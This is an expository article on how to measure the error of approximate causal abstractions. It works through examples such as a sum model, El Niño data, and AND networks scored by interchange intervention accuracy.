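# Error measures for approximate causal abstraction

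## What is a causal abstraction, and what is there to measure when it is not exact?

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one simple. It holds when the simple model predicts the same effects of interventions as the detailed one. For example, a litre of gas contains around 10²² molecules, but a model with a few variables, including temperature and pressure, is usually enough to predict how heating changes the pressure. Whether that model is right about heating depends on how its variables relate to the molecules, and the theory of causal abstraction makes that dependence precise. The theory took shape in the second half of the 2010s. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now use it to ask whether a short, readable algorithm is a fair description of what a network computes.

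Exact agreement between a high-level model and the system it describes is rare. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses as its running example a small model of El Niño that Chalupka, Eberhardt and others derived in 2016 from grids of wind speeds and sea surface temperatures. The model's predictions were close to the actual outcomes but did not match them, and Beckers and colleagues argue that this is generally true of high-level models in science. Stating how close such a model comes requires a number, and there are several candidate measures, all of which start from the exact case.

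### Models, contexts and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation that sets each variable from its causes, and background inputs that come from outside the model. The literature calls the variables endogenous and the background inputs exogenous. A context is one setting of all the background inputs. The models below contain no causal loops, so in any given context, solving the equations in order gives every variable exactly one value. A probabilistic model adds a probability for each context. Zennaro's review of the field, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), defines the equations as deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the background inputs.

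An intervention sets some variables to chosen values instead of using their usual equations. The other equations still apply, and the effects spread through them.

Here is a model small enough to check by hand. Its variables are X1 and X2, which range over 0 to 3, and Y, which ranges over 0 to 7. Two background inputs, U1 and U2, fix X1 and X2 directly, so there are 16 contexts, all equally likely. The remaining equation is Y = X1 + X2. In the context U1 = 2, U2 = 0 the model gives X1 = 2, X2 = 0 and Y = 2. Set X1 to 3 in that context and Y becomes 3, while X2 stays at 0. Set Y to 7 instead and neither X1 nor X2 moves, because effects do not run back up to causes. (The sum never exceeds 6, so Y reaches 7 only when somebody puts it there.)

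The simpler model has two variables: S, which ranges over 0 to 6, and Y, which again ranges over 0 to 7. A single background input fixes S, and Y = S. The model with X1 and X2 is the low-level model, and the model with S is the high-level model.

### Two routes to the same place

Three maps connect the levels. The abstraction map, τ, turns a low-level state into a high-level state. Here it adds X1 and X2 to get S and leaves Y unchanged, so it maps the 128 possible low-level states onto all 56 high-level ones. A second map, τ_U, does the same for contexts by adding U1 and U2. It turns the 16 equally likely contexts into seven with unequal probabilities, from 1/16 each for sums of 0 and 6 to 4/16 for a sum of 3. The intervention map, ω, turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. For example, setting X1 to 1 and X2 to 3 becomes setting S to 4.

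Now take that intervention in the context U1 = 2, U2 = 0 and follow it up to the high level in two ways.

- Intervene, then map up: the low-level model ends in X1 = 1, X2 = 3, Y = 4, and τ turns this into S = 4, Y = 4.
- Map up, then intervene: the context becomes 2 and the intervention becomes "set S to 4", after which the high-level model gives S = 4, Y = 4.

The results agree. They must also agree in the other 15 contexts, because the intervention overrides both background inputs. Setting Y to 7 is a slightly harder test because the context still affects the result. In the same context, the low-level model ends in X1 = 2, X2 = 0, Y = 7, which maps to S = 2, Y = 7. The high-level model, with background input 2 and Y set to 7, ends in the same state.

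Write L(u, i) for the state that the low-level model reaches in context u under intervention i, and H for the same thing at the high level. The abstraction is exact when

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every intervention i that the modeller allows.

The example passes because Y depends on X1 and X2 only through their sum. Real aggregates often fail this condition. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, describe early studies that treated total cholesterol as the cause of heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart, so some experiments found that raising it did harm and others found that it helped. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can raise the total equally, so no equation for heart disease in terms of the total alone could have been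 right about both diets.

### Why setting X1 alone has no counterpart

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a rule that derives ω from τ. For each low-level intervention, the rule applies τ to every low-level state compatible with that intervention, whether or not the equations can produce that state. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that high-level one. Otherwise, ω is undefined for that low-level intervention.

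The rule maps "set X1 to 1, set X2 to 3" to "set S to 4". The states compatible with the first intervention have those two values and any Y, so they map to the states with S = 4 and any Y, which are the states compatible with the second. The rule gives no match for "set X1 to 1" alone. X2 can still be anything from 0 to 3, so S can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. No high-level intervention leaves S with exactly those four values, because setting S leaves one value and not setting it leaves all seven.

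Rubenstein and colleagues point out a quicker way to see the problem. An intervention on a high-level variable makes that variable constant. With X1 held at 1, both high-level variables, S and Y, still vary with X2, so no high-level intervention can have produced the result. The result also differs from what the system does without intervention, since S is now uniform over 1 to 4.

The low-level model has 225 interventions, counting "do nothing" as one, and the rule gives a counterpart to 153 of them. The other 72 all set exactly one of X1 and X2. Each has a definite effect on Y in the low-level model, but the high-level model makes no prediction about it, so an error measure built on ω leaves it out.

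Several low-level interventions can share one high-level counterpart. Three settings of the pair, (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), amount to "set S to 4", while only (0, 0) amounts to "set S to 0". One can therefore also start with a high-level intervention and ask which low-level ones carry it out. Lorenz and Tull (2026) formalise both directions in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* and argue that the downward one, from high level to low, is more fundamental, although most authors present the upward one.

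### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

The definition above tightens an earlier one by Rubenstein and colleagues, the exact transformation, which compares probability distributions instead of individual states. For each low-level intervention in a chosen set, intervening and then mapping up must give the same distribution as the high-level model under the matching intervention, which ω assigns. The modeller may choose any ω that meets two conditions. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, and ω must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by setting further variables, the same must hold of their high-level counterparts.

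The order condition prevents ω from pairing doing nothing at the low level with an intervention at the high level. In one of their examples, which uses the same sum map, X2 always equals −X1, so the sum is 0 without any intervention. The high-level intervention "set the sum to 0" gives the same result, so without the order condition ω could pair the two and every distribution would still match.

Beckers and Halpern objected that the definition is too permissive even with this condition, because two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. This happens when each model puts all its probability on a single context, the only allowed intervention is the empty one, and τ maps every state of one model to the one state that actually occurs in the other. Their remedy is to require a match for every distribution over low-level contexts, which amounts to requiring a context map like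 τ_U that works one context at a time.

Freedom in choosing ω also causes trouble. Suppose that X2 copies X1 in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. The copying model allows only interventions on X1, and the independent model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs each intervention that sets X1 to x with the one that sets both variables to x, the two models again count as transformations of each other, with τ as the identity. But if τ changes nothing, ω should not turn an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two. The rule that derives ω from τ prevents this. Beckers and Halpern also require every high-level state to be the image under τ of some low-level state. They call the result a τ-abstraction. It is a strong τ-abstraction if the modeller also allows every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart,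 and these counterparts include every possible high-level intervention.

Constructive abstraction, the version they expect to be most useful in practice, requires τ to compute each high-level variable from its own separate group of low-level variables. τ may also ignore some low-level variables, which are called unmapped. The sum example qualifies because X1 and X2 form the group for S, Y forms its own group, and no variables are unmapped. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that any constructive abstraction can be broken down into three operations: first dropping the unmapped variables, then merging each group into a single variable, and finally merging values that the high-level model does not distinguish. In the sum example, nothing is dropped, X1 and X2 merge into one variable with 16 values, and those values merge into seven sums.

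Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong τ-abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. Wentworth doubts this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. His original example treated a fluid model as an abstraction of colliding particles, but he withdrew it after finding that it was not a τ-abstraction. In his replacement, the low-level model shuffles some variables by a random permutation and the high-level model unshuffles them. Every unshuffled variable depends on the permutation, so the groups of low-level variables that determine them overlap, which a constructive abstraction does not allow. He did not rule out that some other map between the same two models is constructive, so the example is suggestive but does not refute the conjecture.

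The strong version can also be too demanding. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Setting the mass to some positive number still leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height are free, so the rule matches this intervention with doing nothing at the high level. But changing the mass changes the energies, so intervening and then mapping to the high level gives a different result from mapping first and then doing nothing. The abstraction is exact only if the modeller disallows interventions on mass alone. Exactness therefore depends on the list of allowed interventions as well as on the two models and the map. Lorenz and Tull report that there is still no consensus on which of these closely related notions suits which situation.

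### The general form of an error

When the two routes do not meet, the obvious thing to measure is how far apart they end. Let D be some distance between high-level results. For one context and one intervention the discrepancy is

D( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

and an abstraction error aggregates these discrepancies over contexts and interventions, for example by taking the largest or a weighted average. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, write the general measure in essentially this way and treat the existing proposals as versions of it. Geiger and colleagues have a close relative, made up of a function that compares two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. They have no separate contexts, because in their models the inputs are ordinary variables that an intervention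 can set. Their comparing function may also score similarity, in which case a high number is good news.

The general form leaves three choices open.

The first thing to choose is the set of interventions to test, because the score only includes discrepancies that a tested intervention reveals. People disagree about which interventions the set should contain.

Taking the maximum error counts only the worst case, while taking an average requires a weight for each case, and equal weights may not be neutral. If all 16 joint settings of X1 and X2 count equally, "set S to 3" gets four times the weight of "set S to 0", because four settings produce the first and only one produces the second. Errors must also be combined across contexts, again by a maximum or a weighted average. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) uses one rule to combine errors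 over interventions and another to combine them over environments, the paper's term for probability distributions over contexts. According to the paper, earlier work typically fixed one environment and took either the average or the maximum over interventions.

Finally, Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of the distance D to the user on principle. One researcher may care whether a model predicts people's height correctly but not whether it predicts their gender correctly, while another may have the opposite priorities. Each can weight the variables accordingly.

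These choices also affect what a score of zero means. For the worst-case measure of Beckers and colleagues, the error is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact on the allowed interventions. Felekis and colleagues show that for their measure, which is an average, zero guarantees agreement only with probability one under the chosen weights. The error on an intervention with weight zero can still be arbitrarily large.

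When contexts are random, the result also depends on whether we compare the models in each context or pool the contexts first. Suppose a fair coin sets Y to 0 or 1 in the low-level model, and the same coin sets Y to the opposite value in the high-level model. The two values of Y differ in every context. After pooling, both models give Y = 1 half the time, so any distance between the two distributions is zero. (A context map that swaps heads and tails would remove the disagreement, and some measures use the most favourable context map.) Rubenstein's exact transformation compares pooled distributions, whereas the condition on L and H above is stricter because it must hold in each context.

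### Four distances between distributions

When a measure compares distributions, D must be a distance or divergence between them. Four are common in this literature. Let P be the distribution mapped up from the low level and Q the distribution the high-level model predicts.

The **total variation distance** between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With only two outcomes, it is the difference between the probabilities they give to either outcome.

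**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, written KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It measures how badly Q predicts data that come from P. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. The divergence is infinite if Q gives probability zero to an outcome that can happen under P.

**Jensen–Shannon distance** avoids both features by comparing P and Q with their even mixture. It is the square root of the average of the KL divergences from P and Q to that mixture. With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1. It is a metric, so the distance from A to C never exceeds the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which omits the square root, can violate this inequality.

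**Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance you must move probability to turn P into Q. Unlike the others, it requires a measure of distance between outcomes.

In a two-outcome example, P gives each outcome probability 1/2. We compare P with two predictions, one that gives the lower outcome probability 0.9 and one that gives it probability 1. Logarithms are to base 2.

| | Q = (0.9, 0.1) | Q = (1, 0) |
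|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.74 | infinite |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.53 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Wasserstein, outcomes 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein, outcomes 0 and 7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Raising a probability from 0.9 to 1 is a modest change by most of these measures but an unbounded one by KL(P‖Q). Relabelling the outcomes from 0 and 1 to 0 and 7 changes only the Wasserstein distance.

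The measures differ most clearly when each route gives a single value with certainty, as it does for any one context in the sum example. If one route gives Y = 4 and the other gives Y = 5, total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance are both 1, their maximum, KL divergence is infinite, and Wasserstein distance is 1. If the second route gives Y = 7 instead, Wasserstein distance rises to 3 and the others do not change. When computed for each context and then averaged, total variation is therefore the share of contexts in which the two models disagree, and Wasserstein distance is the average size of the difference between their values of Y.

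## How do Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern measure the distance between two levels?

Beckers and colleagues score a high-level model by its worst prediction. They look for the allowed intervention and the context that leave the two routes furthest apart, and that distance is the error. With D as the distance between high-level states, the definition is

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of max over u and i of D( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

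Here i runs over the allowed low-level interventions, u over the low-level contexts, and τ_U over all surjective context maps, which reach every high-level context. Beckers and Halpern's rule determines the intervention map ω from τ, and the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones. If d_τ is at most α, H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L.

### The formula from the inside out

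The innermost part, D, must be a metric, so it is zero only between identical states.

Suppose we change the sum model so that Y is 7 when X1 is 1 and X2 is 3, but is still X1 + X2 otherwise. The high-level model keeps Y = S. Let D be the difference in S plus the difference in Y. If we set X1 to 1 and X2 to 3, the low-level model ends in a state that maps to S = 4, Y = 7, while the high-level model gives S = 4, Y = 4, so the distance is 3.

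The next step is to take the maximum. Of the 153 interventions with a high-level counterpart, 151 show no discrepancy in any context. Doing nothing shows a discrepancy in one of the 16 contexts, and setting the pair to (1, 3) shows one in all 16. The error is still 3, because the maximum does not depend on how many cases have no discrepancy.

The outermost step picks the context map that makes this maximum as small as possible. Beckers and colleagues minimise here because they think the context map plays no major role. The error is therefore zero for the coin that the two models represent in opposite ways. But the same map must be used for every intervention, and it must reach every high-level context, so it cannot leave out a context in which the high-level model predicts badly. In the spoiled sum model, no context map reduces the error, because setting both X1 and X2 overrides the background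 inputs.

A small α is a strong guarantee because, under the best context map, no allowed intervention in any context produces an error above α. The average error therefore cannot exceed α either, however likely each context is. However, a single rare case can make α large even if the model is right everywhere else.

### El Niño

Their running example starts from real data. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, took 13,140 maps of wind over the equatorial Pacific and as many maps of sea surface temperature. Each is a weekly average on a grid of 9 by 55 points, from the years 1979 to 2014. Their algorithm sorted the wind maps into four states and the temperature maps into four states. In principle, two wind maps belong to the same state if they make every temperature map equally likely. (In practice the algorithm compares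 only the average temperature map that goes with each, which is much easier to estimate.)

One of the four temperature states matched El Niño, although the algorithm was given no description of it. About three quarters of the maps in that state pass the conventional threshold of half a degree above normal in the region climatologists watch. The state occurred only with unusually westerly wind near the equator. Given that wind, the temperature state was El Niño a quarter of the time and "warm" the rest.

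In the version of Beckers and colleagues, the low-level variables are the wind map and the temperature map, and the high-level variables are the wind state C and the temperature state E. Unmeasured background inputs may affect both. The function τ replaces each map with its state. When a particular wind map is imposed in a particular context, the low-level model produces a temperature map, which τ converts to a value of E. The high-level model gives another value of E when C is set to the state of the same wind map. The discrepancy is the distance between these two values, and the error is the largest discrepancy over all wind maps and contexts.

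That test is hard to pass, because many different wind maps count as the same setting of C. The error is zero only if all of them lead to the same temperature state whenever the high-level context is the same. Chalupka and colleagues make a similar point about their own, probabilistic condition. They argue that almost no system satisfies it strictly, so anyone who talks about large-scale climate variables must be assuming that it holds approximately.

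Beckers and colleagues don't calculate the error in this example, and it couldn't be calculated from these data alone. The data are observational, so the one-in-four chance of El Niño is an observed frequency, which may differ from the chance if a westerly wind were imposed. Chalupka and colleagues add that the ocean also affects the wind, so drawing the causal arrow only from wind to ocean is a simplification. They suggest running the interventions in a detailed climate simulation, which would provide the missing low-level model.

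### Why the user chooses the metric

The four temperature states have no built-in distances, so we have to choose them, and either of two choices is acceptable. If we count any mismatch as 1, d_τ can only be 0 or 1, which shows whether the abstraction is exact but not how large the error is. If we use the difference in average temperature, d_τ is more informative, because mistaking El Niño for "warm" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for La Niña, its cold counterpart.

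Beckers and colleagues put their example of height and gender into a formula. The model has five variables, and the distance between two states is

√( w1(x1 − x1′)² + … + w5(x5 − x5′)² )

with one weight for each variable. Let X3 be gender, coded 0 or 1, and X4 height in centimetres. A prediction gets the gender wrong and the height wrong by 10 cm, and everything else right. A researcher with w3 = 0 and w4 = 1 records an error of 10. One with w3 = 1 and w4 = 0 records an error of 1. If the first researcher switches to metres, the 10 becomes 0.1. A value of α therefore means nothing until we know the metric and its units.

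This example contains a small slip. With a weight of zero, two states that differ only in gender are at distance zero, so the formula is no longer a metric. An error of zero then no longer implies an exact abstraction, since a model could be wrong about gender in every case and still have zero error. A researcher who does not care about gender can avoid the problem by leaving it out of the high-level model. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to choosing a metric at all, partly because modellers would have to rank the importance of variables they have only just invented.

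### Three ways to soften the worst case

When contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues offer three alternatives. Each still takes the minimum over context maps, but only over maps that carry the low-level probabilities exactly onto the high-level ones. If no such map exists, the error is undefined. For example, sixteen equally likely low-level contexts can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/16, so no map works if the high-level model gives S = 0 a probability of 0.05.

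**Expected distance.** For each intervention, average the distance over contexts, then take the worst intervention:

max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) · D( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

This helps when an error depends on a rare context. In the spoiled sum model, doing nothing now contributes only 3/16, since the bad context has probability 1/16. But setting the pair to (1, 3) causes the same error in every context, so the average error, and therefore the score, is still 3. Beckers and colleagues state that a score of zero is again equivalent to exact abstraction, which they define here as equality of two distributions. The equivalence is less obvious than in the deterministic case, because the measure still compares states context by context.

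**Probability of a serious error.** Some users accept small errors but worry about large ones. They can measure the probability that the distance reaches a threshold β, again for the worst intervention. In the spoiled model, this probability is 1 for β = 3 and 0 for β = 4. It does not depend on how far an error exceeds β.

**Intervention distribution.** Both of these measures still depend on the worst low-level intervention. Beckers and colleagues think this often misses the point of an abstraction, which is to ignore rare low-level cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average is 70°F. We usually know something about how the high-level intervention happens. For example, if the heater has a fan, fairly even temperatures are far more likely.

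An intervention distribution expresses this knowledge. For each high-level intervention j it gives the probability Pr(i | j) that low-level intervention i was the one that carried it out. The error becomes

max over j of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_i Pr(i | j) · D( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), j) )

so contexts and implementations are both averages, and only the choice of high-level intervention remains a worst case. "Set S to 4" has three implementations. If they are equally likely, their distances of 3, 0 and 0 average to 1. If the pair (1, 3) comes up only once in a hundred times, the average drops to 0.03. The worst high-level intervention is then doing nothing, at 3/16.

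| Version | Contexts | Interventions | Error in the spoiled sum model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | worst case | worst low-level one | 3 |
| Expected distance | average | worst low-level one | 3 |
| Probability that distance reaches 3 | total probability of bad contexts | worst low-level one | 1 |
| Intervention distribution, equal weights | average | average over implementations, then worst high-level one | 1 |
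| Intervention distribution, (1, 3) at 1% | average | average over implementations, then worst high-level one | 0.19 |

The choice between the worst-case and average versions can change which high-level model looks better. Suppose a rival model predicts Y = 5 when S is 4, and otherwise agrees with Y = S. Its errors on the three implementations are 2, 1 and 1. Its deterministic error is the largest of these, 2, which is lower than the original model's 3 even though no setting with sum 4 produces Y = 5. With equal weights, its average error is 4/3, which is higher than the original's 1.

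Beckers and colleagues require Pr(i | j) to be positive for every allowed intervention i that ω maps to j. The superheated corner can therefore get a tiny weight but not zero, and the modeller can exclude it only by removing it from the allowed interventions. They also take the probabilities as given. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) derives similar weights, which it calls an intervention decoder, by applying Bayes' rule to a prior over low-level settings, though the modeller still has to choose that prior. In the sum model, a uniform prior gives each of the three ways to make 4 a weight of one third.

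The decoder averages the outcome distributions of the low-level interventions to define what the high-level intervention does. The formula above instead averages distances, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If one implementation raises Y by 3 above the prediction and an equally likely one lowers it by 3 below, the mean of Y is exactly as predicted, but the average distance is 3. Beckers and colleagues obscure this difference in the caption to their illustration of the climate case, which describes a distance between two expectations.

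Felekis and colleagues point out that the framework offers no way to consider only a plausible subset of environments. Their own learning method takes the worst environment within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed one and averages over interventions. This is nearly the reverse of the expected-distance version, which fixes the environment and takes the worst intervention.

### Distances between causal graphs

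Researchers more commonly compare causal models by their graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose connecting arrow is missing, added or reversed. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, showed that this distance may reveal little about interventions. In their true graph, X1 causes X2 and both cause Y1, Y2 and Y3. One estimate adds an arrow from Y1 to Y2, and another reverses the arrow between X1 and X2. Each has a Hamming distance of 1 from the true graph.

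Their alternative, the structural intervention distance, counts ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph can give a wrong distribution for one variable when we set the other. The added arrow scores 0, because adjusting for a superfluous parent still gives the correct distribution when the distributions are known. The reversed arrow scores 8 out of 20, because it gives wrong effects of X1 and X2 on each other and on all three Y variables. The measure is not symmetric, since a missing arrow increases the distance but a superfluous one does not.

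Beckers and colleagues also want to compare predictions about interventions, but they want to measure how much two distributions differ. The structural intervention distance only shows whether they differ. It also requires two graphs over the same variables, so it can't compare levels. Finally, it sets only one variable at a time, which can miss differences between models. For example, let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. In a second model, Y is a third independent fair coin. Setting only X1 or only X2 leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models, so Y's distribution differs between the models only when both are set.

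### Splitting the error into approximation and abstraction

When a high-level model is inaccurate, one would like to know whether an approximation caused the error and at which level it was introduced. Beckers and colleagues split the ideal gas law into an approximation, which assumes that molecules collide without friction, and an abstraction, which replaces their kinetic energy with a temperature. They measure the approximation step with d_max, the same worst-case distance applied to two models that differ only in their equations. This requires no maps, because both models have the same variables, contexts and interventions.

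If the abstraction comes first and the approximation second, the error bound stays the same. Suppose H is an exact abstraction of L, and H′ is a model within α of H. Then H′ is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L (their Proposition 5.1), because τ(L(u, i)) equals the prediction of H in every case, and H′ is within α of that prediction.

In the opposite order, the bound includes a conversion factor. Suppose L approximates the true low-level model L′ to within α, and H is an exact abstraction of L. Here α is a distance between low-level states, while the error of H is a distance between high-level states, and τ may increase or decrease distances when it maps low-level states to high-level ones. Proposition 5.2 bounds the error of H by kα, where k is the largest ratio, over contexts and interventions, of the high-level distance between the results of L and L′ to the low-level distance between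 them.

For example, let L′ and L have 100 variables, and let L be off by 0.1 in the same direction on each. The Euclidean distance between the two states is 1. If τ adds the variables up, the sums differ by 10, so k is 10. If τ takes their mean, the means differ by 0.1, so k is 0.1. The mean would be off by less if the errors were independent, because they would partly cancel, whereas a sum accumulates them. Computing k as defined requires knowing both low-level models in full, and with that knowledge one could compute the error of H directly. The largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between any two low-level states is cruder, but computing it requires only τ and the two metrics.

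So combining an approximation with an exact abstraction always gives an approximate abstraction, but some approximate abstractions cannot be split into these two steps. In Example 5.3, the low-level variables A, B and C can each be 0 or 1. There is only one context, and without intervention all three are 0. In the high-level model, the variables D and E are always 0. The map τ sets D to 1 if A and B differ, and E to 1 if B and C differ. The allowed interventions are to do nothing, to set A, or to set B. Setting A or B alone leaves every combination of D and E possible, so ω maps all of these interventions to doing nothing, and the high-level prediction is always (0, 0).

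| Intervention | A, B, C | D, E after mapping up | Euclidean distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or A to 0, or B to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A to 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| B to 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | √2 |

The error is √2. With an intervention distribution that weights the five interventions equally, it would be about 0.48. No new low-level equations could make the same high-level model exact. D and E would have to stay at 0, so A, B and C would always have to be equal. Setting A would then have to change B, and setting B would have to change A, so each would be a cause of the other, and the theory does not allow such loops. Changing the high-level equations does not work either, because "do nothing" in a single context can have only one result and the table contains three.

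In Example 5.3 both D and E depend on B, so τ is not constructive. Example 5.4 shows that problems can remain even when the map is constructive. Its low-level model is a chain in which X1 copies the background input U, X2 copies X1, and X3 copies X2. The high-level variable Y1 is the pair (X1, X3), and Y2 is X2. The high-level equations are Y1 = (U, U) and Y2 = the first entry of Y1. The modeller may set X1 and X3 only together.

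In the context U = 0, setting the pair to (1, 0) makes X2 equal to 1, and setting it to (0, 1) makes X2 equal to 0, so Y2 must depend on Y1 in any exact high-level model. But setting X2 to 0 gives the pair (0, 0), and setting X2 to 1 gives (0, 1), so Y1 must also depend on Y2. These dependencies form a loop because one half of the pair is upstream of X2 and the other half is downstream. No loop-free high-level model over these variables is therefore an exact abstraction of the chain, so the error cannot be the result of an exact abstraction followed by an approximation.

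The other order works here, because the high-level model becomes exactly right if X3 copies U instead of X2. If distance counts the binary entries that differ, this change moves the low-level model by 1, and the original high-level error is also 1. Theorem 5.6 generalises the repair: for any constructive τ, one can find low-level equations that make an approximate abstraction exact, and the search takes time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number of contexts. For maps in general, Beckers and colleagues show only that one can check a proposed split in polynomial time.

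As stated, the theorem is too strong. Dropping C and E from Example 5.3 gives a counterexample. The only high-level variable is then D, which is 1 when A and B differ, and τ is constructive with A and B as D's group. Setting A alone or B alone still counts as doing nothing, and D must still be 0, so A and B again have to copy each other. The error in the proof is that it assigns each intervention a low-level state that τ sends to the right high-level state, without ensuring that this state keeps the values the intervention has set. The theorem holds if every allowed intervention sets, within each group, either nothing or enough to fix the high-level value. Example 5.4 meets this condition, and so does the climate example when interventions set whole wind maps.

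Even then, the theorem does not limit how far the new low-level model is from the old one. The construction writes the high-level equations into the low-level variables and uses neither α nor the old low-level equations. If the sum model is paired with a high-level model in which Y is always 0, the error is at least 6, and the theorem still supplies a low-level model in which Y is always 0. To learn whether a high-level model is a fair simplification of something close to the real system, one has to compute d_max between the two low-level models separately.

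## What does interchange intervention accuracy count?

The worst-case distance suits models small enough to write out in full. A neural network can have thousands of hidden units with continuous values, so running every intervention is impossible, and a single odd input can make the distance large. Interpretability researchers mostly measure how often the network and the proposed algorithm agree instead. They copy part of the network's internal state from one run into another, make the matching change in the algorithm, and check whether both then produce the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the outputs match.

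### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, proposed the measure and illustrated it with a tiny network that computes AND. It has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and two hidden units:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

The network outputs h1 + h2 − 1 and predicts "true" if the output is above 0. In the proposed algorithm, V1 copies the first input, V2 copies the second, and the answer is V1 AND V2. The alignment pairs h1 with V1 and h2 with V2.

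| Input | h1 | h2 | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The network is right on all four inputs. An interchange intervention on h1 goes like this:

1. Choose a base input, say (false, true), and a source input, say (true, false).
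2. Run the network on the source and note that h1 is 0.45.
3. Run it on the base with h1 held at 0.45. The other unit keeps its base value of 0.50, so the output is −0.05 and the prediction is "false".
4. Do the same in the algorithm. V1 is true on the source and V2 is true on the base, so the answer is "true".

The answers differ, so this swap counts as an error. The base input corresponds to the context in the earlier examples, "set h1 to 0.45" is the low-level intervention, and "set V1 to true" is its high-level counterpart.

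For one variable V aligned with hidden units h, the score is

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ over b and s of [ H(b, V ← V(s)) = L(b, h ← h(s)) ]

where the base b and the source s each run over all n inputs. H and L, which stood for whole states above, here stand only for the final answers of the algorithm and the network. The square bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they do not. Networks usually produce a score for each possible answer, and the highest-scoring one counts as the network's answer. When base and source are the same input the swap changes nothing, so those pairs simply test ordinary accuracy.

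### Six disagreements in 32

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables to swap there are 32 tests. The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of them, which gives 81.25%. Three of the disagreements come from swapping h1:

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, true | true, true | true | 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 |
| true, true | true, false | true | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 |
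| false, true | true, false | true | 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 |

The other three are the corresponding cases for h2. All six have the same cause. Each hidden unit carries mostly one input but also 0.05 of the other. When both inputs are true, the output is above 0 only because of these two small contributions, and a swap can remove one or both of them.

In four of the six cases the output is exactly 0, which counts as "false". If it counted as "true", or if the network's bias were slightly higher, IIA would be 93.75%. But 81.25% is less impressive than it sounds, because in 24 of the 32 tests the swap should not change the answer, so hidden units with no influence on the output would score 75%. The network gets the right answer on four of the eight swaps that should change it.

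Geiger and colleagues then train the network on a single swap, using the algorithm's answer as the target. One update raises the weight of x1 in h1 from 0.45 to about 0.50 and makes similar small changes elsewhere. The network then agrees with the algorithm on all 32 tests, so IIA is 100%. It gives the same answers as before on the four ordinary inputs, so measuring ordinary accuracy could not have detected the difference.

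### Swapping directions instead of units

A low score may only mean that somebody chose the wrong units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give another AND network in which this happens. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The output is h1 + h2 − 1.8. This network also gets all four inputs right. But when the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), swapping h1 gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network predicts "false" where the algorithm gives "true". The network and the algorithm disagree on two of the 32 tests, so IIA is 93.75%.

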